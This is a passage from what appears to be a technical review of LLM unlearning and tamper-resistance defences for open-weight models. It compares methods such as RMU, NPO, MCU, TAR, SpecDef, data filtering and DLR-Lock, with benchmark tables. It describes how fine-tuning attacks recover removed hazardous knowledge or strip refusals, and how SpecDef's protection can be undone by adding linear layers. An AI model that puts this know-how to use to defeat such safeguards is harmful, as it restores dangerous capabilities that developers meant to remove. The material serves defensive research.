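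| Method | Distance | Alignment gap × 100 | Extraction after unlearning | After retained data | After forgotten and retained data | General ability after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | – | – | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 | 0.486 |
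| Forget–retain pruning, milder | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 | 0.494 |
| Forget–retain pruning, stronger | 111.5 | 3.159 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.384 |

The milder version of the new method moved the weights less than selective pruning did, yet the model recovered less of what it had been trained to forget. General ability was about the same with both methods. The contrast was sharper in a 3-billion-weight model, where NPO moved the weights by 1.5 and selective pruning moved them by 192. After training on retained data, extraction was 0.108 for NPO and 0.299 for selective pruning.

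Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 for the alignment gap and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Without the method designed around the score, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the feed-forward weights of a model with 14 billion weights. The noise moved the weights a distance of about 404, close to the 443 for their pruning method, but accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, compared with 42.9% after pruning. The noisy model didn't recover anything during further training because it had hardly lost anything, so it would have seemed robust in a test that measured only distance and recovery.

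The score mainly separates pruning from methods that make small changes to many weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less useful for choosing among methods that make small changes. In their averages for both Llama models, RMU had the highest alignment gap of the four such methods and also recovered the most. The argument about silent inputs also weakens when further training includes forgotten text, because that text makes the inputs active again.

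Pruning also substantially reduces general performance. In the 14-billion-weight model, it lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while accuracy on the cybersecurity questions stayed well above chance.

### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues looked for the explanation in the model's internal states instead of its weights. They collected these states for the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which they vary most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Gradient ascent changed the states mainly along the dominant components. Further training often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the change along the minor components.

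Their explanation is that dominant components carry features shared by many texts, so training on almost any related text rebuilds them. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the internal states before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes toward the minor components.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after up to 100 passes through 80% of the forget set. MLP Breaking trains the outputs of the feed-forward layers to be perpendicular to their original values. CIR, an earlier technique, removes common directions from each unlearning gradient. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimization, optimizes for weights that can change slightly while the loss stays low. Each pair of figures shows accuracy after unlearning and the highest accuracy reached during relearning, after smoothing.

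| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | MMLU after unlearning biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| NPO | 23.9% → 57.1% | 25.9% → 66.7% | 51.9% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking, MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 64.8% |
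| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.5% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 64.9% |

This is a large improvement since 2024. Models treated with the best methods stayed close to chance after far more training than Łucki and colleagues' ten examples, even though the training data came from the forgotten subject itself. These methods also lowered MMLU scores by less than one point. Models treated with NPO still recovered the forgotten knowledge almost completely.

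Most of the improvement came from CIR. Without it, MCU lowered the relearned accuracy of MLP Breaking by only 3.8 points on cybersecurity and 1.3 on biology. The benefit of adding MCU to CIR is less certain, because the held-out fifth contains only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions. One biology question changes the score by 3.4 points, more than the 3.3-point difference between CIR with and without MCU. Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of components to remove by looking for low relearned accuracy. With two components instead of eight, the biology score after relearning was 36.7%, worse than without MCU. Better evidence comes from two other models, Gemma2 9B and Qwen3 8B, where adding MCU reduced the rise in accuracy in all six tests.

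That rise can be misleading when methods start from different accuracies. MLP Breaking with CIR started at 20.2% on cybersecurity, below chance, so part of its rise was a return to chance. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared models with nearly equal accuracy after unlearning. MCU still lowered accuracy after relearning, from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology.

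### Flat and sharp regions

Sharpness-aware minimization gives another account of why unlearning fails. Ordinary unlearning may stop at weights where the knowledge is hidden but a small step would reveal it. SAM instead trains against the worst nearby change, by minimizing

max L(θ + ε) over all changes ε up to a chosen size

where L is the unlearning loss. The aim resembles that of a certified box, but there is no proof that the knowledge stays hidden throughout the neighborhood, and further training can leave it.

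Xiao and colleagues' full results are more evenly balanced between SAM and MCU than their description, which calls SAM's benefits limited and inconsistent and MCU's more reliable. On cybersecurity, SAM did better than MCU when combined with MLP Breaking and CIR (see table). On biology, SAM beat MCU when each was added to MLP Breaking alone (48.5% against 57.5% after relearning) and to RMU with CIR (33.0% against 39.5%), although general ability was lower with SAM in both cases.

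Flatness may also be the wrong goal for the forgotten data. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) prove for a small image network that SAM limits the memorizing of noise in retained data but loses this advantage on the forget set. Their best method trains one part of the model to be flat on the retain set and the other to be sharp on the forget set. They judged success partly by membership inference, an attempt to tell whether an example was in the training data. This is a different test from relearning, so their result doesn't show whether sharp or flat regions resist recovery better.

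### How recovery grows with training

Xiao and colleagues also derive a formula for recovery over time. After T steps of further training, the share of the change reversed along component k is approximately

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance of the internal states along that component and c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. When further training has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 2.3% along the second. After 100 times as many steps, the second also reaches 90%.

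The formula predicts that recovery is delayed, but that every component with any variance eventually recovers. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that minor components encode details peculiar to single examples, so their gradients cancel out when training uses other examples. This would keep facts forgotten if they are missing from the new training data, but not if they appear in it. The formula's derivation is also incomplete, because it shows that the average squared gradient along a component is proportional to the variance but states the rate of recovery without deriving it. It also assumes that the network is almost linear in its weights.

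Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose scoring the whole course of relearning instead of its end point. Their measure adds up, over all training steps, how far the error on the forget set is above its minimum. A model that relearns slowly gets a high score. For a convex loss and a particular step size, they prove that

0 ≤ delay ≤ (λ₁/λ_d) × (current loss − minimum loss)

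where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss on the forget set. They design their unlearning method to increase both factors on the right.

An upper bound can't guarantee a long delay, however. A developer needs a lower bound for that, and the theorem's lower bound is zero. Suppose the loss is quadratic and curves 100 times more strongly in one direction than in another. The upper bound then allows a delay of 100 times the loss gap. But if unlearning moved the weights only along the steep direction, a single step of the size used in the theorem reverses it completely.

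### Models that never had the knowledge

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed research through mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and concluded that none of the three families of methods they covered makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested removing the material before training. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main training data and 9% from the final stage. In a less strict version, a classifier checked the documents flagged in the final stage and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

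The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the unlearning-style defenses in the same study withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defense that, like RMU, disrupts the internal states produced by harmful text. Filtering therefore prevents accidental recovery much better than unlearning does, because the weights contain little harmful knowledge for unrelated training to uncover.

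Filtering the training data doesn't prevent a model from learning the material later. The most retraining tested used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the amount used in the models' original training, so someone with more data and computing power might be able to teach a model the material. Filtering also requires training a new model, so it can't help with one that a developer has already released.

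Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but none of the models withstood further training combined with the passage.

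## Proved limits on making a model slow to fine-tune

Someone who downloads a model's weights can train them without any freeze, penalty or projection, so the developer can only act before release. One option is to publish weights that work normally but are slow to fine-tune, in the hope that an attacker will run out of time or money.

### Why curvature slows training

Suppose the loss is ½(λ₁w₁² + λ₂w₂²), where λ₁ is the larger curvature. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies w₁ by 1 − ηλ₁ and w₂ by 1 − ηλ₂. If η is larger than 2/λ₁, w₁ grows and training diverges. With the safe choice η = 1/λ₁, w₂ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/κ per step, where κ = λ₁/λ₂. Reducing w₂ to a fraction ε of its starting value takes about

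κ ln(1/ε) steps

For ε = 0.01, that is about 46 steps when κ = 10 and 4,600 when κ = 1,000. The steep direction limits the step size, so progress along the flat direction is slow.

A developer can raise κ without changing what the model does. Suppose a network has two outputs, f(x) = abx and g(x) = cx, and new data require small changes to both. With a = 2 and b = 3, the squared error at x = 1 has a curvature of about a² + b² = 13 for f and 1 for g, so learning g to within 1% takes about 60 steps. Setting a = 0.02 and b = 300 gives the same outputs for every input, but raises the larger curvature to 90,000 and the training time to about 414,000 steps. Anyone who notices the imbalance can change the weights back to 2 and 3.

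### Training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) looks for resistant weights by rehearsing attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that has already gone through unlearning. They simulate 64-step fine-tuning attacks on it, then adjust the original weights so that the attacked versions do worse on hazardous text. They repeat this 750 times, minimizing

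λ₁ × average of L_T(weights after an attack) + λ₂ × L_R(weights before it)

L_T is low when the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text are very uncertain, and L_R is low when the released model keeps its ordinary abilities.

Without a safeguard, Llama 3 8B scored 70.5% on the WMDP biology questions. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 64.9% for RMU. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less resistant to fine-tuning with LoRA and at some learning rates.

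An average is a poor measure of security because an attacker can repeat the training and keep the best result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The best run of each attack recovered more than 60% accuracy. The published figures fell within the range of the reruns, so the original measurements were plausible.

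Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works mainly by causing very large gradients in the first few training steps, which can damage the model before it relearns anything. Training with a learning-rate schedule that avoided this instability recovered the knowledge much more reliably. Training on the retain set alone also recovered most of it. Łucki and colleagues found the same with RMU.

Other defenses have similar problems. *A Few Steps Further* tested six of them on four models for 3,375 fine-tuning steps at three learning rates. All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest rate, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did without a defense. One defense, VAA, kept Zephyr's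 harmfulness at or below 0.069, but the defended Zephyr started with a general ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, another defense trained against simulated attacks. PATCHER kept its advantage over other methods as the number of attack steps grew, but that test used a fixed-size dataset, and an attacker may be able to collect more data.

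### What SpecDef proves

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the curvature argument directly. Its method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of some weight matrices by a factor α and adds compensating layers so that the model's outputs stay the same.

Parts of the loss's Hessian can have the form ABC, where B is one of the network's weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues prove that in this case

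largest curvature ≥ σ(A) σ₁(B) σ(C) cos θ₁ cos θ₂

Here σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of B, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two factors, and the cosines measure how closely the factors' main directions align. Raising σ₁(B) therefore forces the curvature up unless those directions are nearly perpendicular.

High curvature alone doesn't make training slow. The paper's convergence theorems give an upper bound on the number of steps needed, and this bound grows with the curvature. But for the one-weight loss ½λw², one gradient step with learning rate 1/λ reaches the minimum however large λ is. High curvature slows training only if training must also make progress along flatter directions. In practice, SpecDef is designed to force the attacker to use learning rates so small that the updates have no numerical effect.

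The table shows how many steps it took to bring models back to 60% on the WMDP biology questions. SpecDef used α = 10,000 on five randomly chosen layers, after an unlearning method called ELM. The filtered model comes from O'Brien and colleagues.

| Model | Score before training | Steps at lowest learning rate | Steps at highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 20 |
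| RMU | 26% | Not reached in 510 | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached in 510 | 66 |
| Filtered model | 41% | Not tested | 126 |
| ELM and SpecDef | 20% | Diverged | Diverged |

"Diverged" means perplexity doubled. Rosati and colleagues count this as a successful defense because the attacker wants a model that still works. With SpecDef, every run diverged within about 20 steps, so training broke down rather than proceeding slowly.

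A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. When Rosati and colleagues trained Llama on harmful answers at the lowest learning rate, the undefended model took 293 steps to reach a harmfulness score of 0.62. With a multiplier of α = 10,000, the average score was already 0.62 after about 13 steps, although at least one run diverged. Higher curvature makes gradients larger, which speeds up training unless it diverges. Only α = 1 million kept average harmfulness below 0.05 at every learning rate tested.

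SpecDef hardly changed the model's benchmark scores, even with α = 1 billion. But it interferes with all further training, including training on harmless subjects.

### The cost of undoing SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their method. They assume a feed-forward network with bounded inputs and activation functions whose first and second derivatives are small. Under these assumptions, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices.

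Let n be the number of weight matrices and M the largest singular value among them. For any whole number k, an attacker can reduce M to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, without changing the model's outputs. The model's size grows roughly in proportion to k. If M is 1 million, k = 2 reduces it to 1,000, k = 3 to 100 and k = 6 to 10. If the developer raises the barrier by squaring M to 10¹², the attacker only has to double k to 12 to bring it back to 10. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to other common architectures under further technical assumptions.

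The theorem concerns singular values and doesn't prove that training will then succeed, but the paper's experiments suggest that it can. With one protected layer and α = 1 billion, a model with three added layers reached 61% on the biology questions in 30 steps. Another experiment used SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, with every layer protected. Undoing the protection made the model about 4, 6 and 10 times larger for α = 100,000, 1 million and 10 million respectively. Memory use rose from 1.63 to as much as 9.30 GB, and the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The attack still took little compute, because ten steps had been enough to remove the safeguard from the unprotected model.

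Rosati and colleagues say they have proved that controlling the convergence rate cannot make a model secure, but their proof covers only control through curvature. They reject a second approach, moving the weights far from a good solution, because of earlier experiments. Siddiqui and colleagues' results with image classifiers are evidence that distance can sometimes help.

### Why removing information isn't a certificate

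Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model containing no information about a harmful task will not necessarily be slow to relearn it.

An attack's hitting time is the number of updates it needs to bring the average loss on its data down to a chosen level. A certificate is a lower bound on the hitting time, calculated from some property of the released model. The bound must hold for every model and dataset in a stated class. An attack-relative certificate covers one fully specified attack, including the optimizer, the step-size rule and which weights can change. A robust certificate covers a whole family of attacks, so it can't exceed the hitting time of the fastest attack in the family.

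An attack-relative certificate can be perfect for one attack without covering a slightly different one. Suppose the network is abx, the task requires ab = 1, and the released weights are a = b = 0. Both gradients are zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the weights, and its hitting time (the number of steps needed to learn the task) is infinite. But if the attacker first changes each weight to 0.01, seven gradient descent steps of size 1 bring ab to 0.96.

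Rosati and colleagues then consider certificates based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their counterexample is a model with one weight, a, and output aX. The input X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is also X. At a = 0 the output is always 0, so its mutual information with the label is zero. The loss is ½(a − 1)² and its gradient at 0 is −1, so one gradient descent step of size 1 gives a = 1, and the model predicts every label correctly. A model trained without harmful data can be in the same position. A certificate that depends only on mutual information and covers models like this one therefore can't guarantee that fine-tuning takes more than one step when the mutual information is zero.

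They also prove a more general limit. Many weight changes leave a model's outputs the same but affect how fast it trains, such as changing (2, 3) to (0.02, 300). Mutual information is the same for all these versions, so a certificate based on it must give them the same bound, which can't exceed the hitting time of the fastest version.

To test this, they rescaled the query and key weights in O'Brien and colleagues' models without changing the models' outputs. They then trained the models on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates.

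| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Updates to reach 60% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered models' resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization". The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim. Their ceiling implies that one should compare the fastest version of each model, but they compared a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model in its original form. Even with that advantage, the filtered model's held-out accuracy was six points lower. They ran a simple optimizer three times, with far fewer updates than in O'Brien and colleagues' longest runs. The longest-answer rule may also account for some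 of the held-out accuracy. The results do show that the measured advantage of filtering depends partly on how the developer scales the weights.

To certify that a model is slow to fine-tune, a proof would have to limit an attacker's progress throughout every permitted training run. Rosati and colleagues suggest that this would require limits on the step size, on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, and on how that response changes during training. They also prove a convergence theorem, but it gives a number of steps that is enough for an attack to succeed, not the minimum that every attack needs.

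### Making each training step more expensive

In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) propose DLR-Lock, which replaces each feed-forward block with a stack of roughly 140 to 150 thin layers that imitates the block and has about as many weights. A model that is only answering questions can discard each layer's result after using it, but training has to keep these results to compute gradients, or calculate them again. The extra depth therefore adds more memory use or computation for an attacker fine-tuning the model than for an ordinary user.

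A locking factor is the resources needed to adapt the locked model divided by those needed to adapt the original, using the most efficient available attack on each. A lock must achieve its factor for every task and every target performance. The definition excludes attackers who have the resources to train or distill a comparable model themselves.

The proof covers only attackers who store every intermediate result and need the same amount of data for both models. For them, the cost ratio grows at least in proportion to d/r, where d is the width of the model and r is the width of the thin layers. The proof also assumes that the stored results take up most of the memory and that larger batches run proportionally faster. The guarantee is attack-relative, so it doesn't cover an attacker who recalculates intermediate results to save memory, which is a standard technique.

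Sakamoto and colleagues used that technique when they measured how much locking slows the training of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best loss as the original model needed to reach the same loss. Recalculation adds a third to the locked model's computation per token, which raises the ratio to 6.4 for total computation. In GPU-hours the ratio was 109, but this includes the effect of unoptimized code, so it overstates the slowdown a well-prepared attacker would face. The locked model never reached the original's best loss. These measurements cover one task and the attacks tested, so they don't establish a locking factor for all tasks.

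The lock also reduced the model's quality somewhat. Its score fell from 40.3% to 36.8% on MMLU and from 55.9% to 50.7% on an easy science test. In a model with 8 billion weights, the deepest version of the lock made processing take 1.22 times as long for a text of 32,768 tokens and 2.35 times as long for texts of 1,024 tokens.

### What a higher price is worth

Qi and colleagues compare limited claims about safeguards to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. That delay is useful if guards are on their way. But nobody can interrupt an attacker who is training a downloaded model, so a delay helps only if the attacker gives up or can't afford to continue.

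The value of a lock therefore depends on how much compute the attack would take without it. If removing refusal takes one GPU-hour, even a 109-fold increase raises that to only 109 GPU-hours. If teaching a model a difficult new skill takes 100,000 GPU-hours, a 6.4-fold increase adds 540,000 GPU-hours, which could stop many groups.

Attackers can also share the work of unlocking a model. Sakamoto and colleagues found that converting a locked model back to an ordinary one takes about as much compute as locking it did. Suppose unlocking takes 1,000 GPU-hours, each adaptation of the original model takes 10, and the lock multiplies that by 6.4. Unlocking the model first then takes less total compute if attackers make at least 19 adaptations. If the first attacker publishes the unlocked weights, everyone else avoids the extra compute.

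Some defenses rely on attackers lacking skill as well as money. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues expect theirs to deter only attackers with little skill or few resources. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that if attackers have an AI model that can help with the engineering, defending against them is largely a matter of raising their costs. A defense that is hard to understand but cheap to undo will then lose much of its value.

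If the aim is only to prevent accidental loss of a behavior, these methods don't have to withstand someone trying to undo them. SpecDef could stop a user from unintentionally training away a model's refusals, but it would also stop the useful training the user wanted to do. DLR-Lock also makes harmless fine-tuning require more resources. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues propose making models resist training only on particular kinds of data, which would be much more practical for ordinary users.
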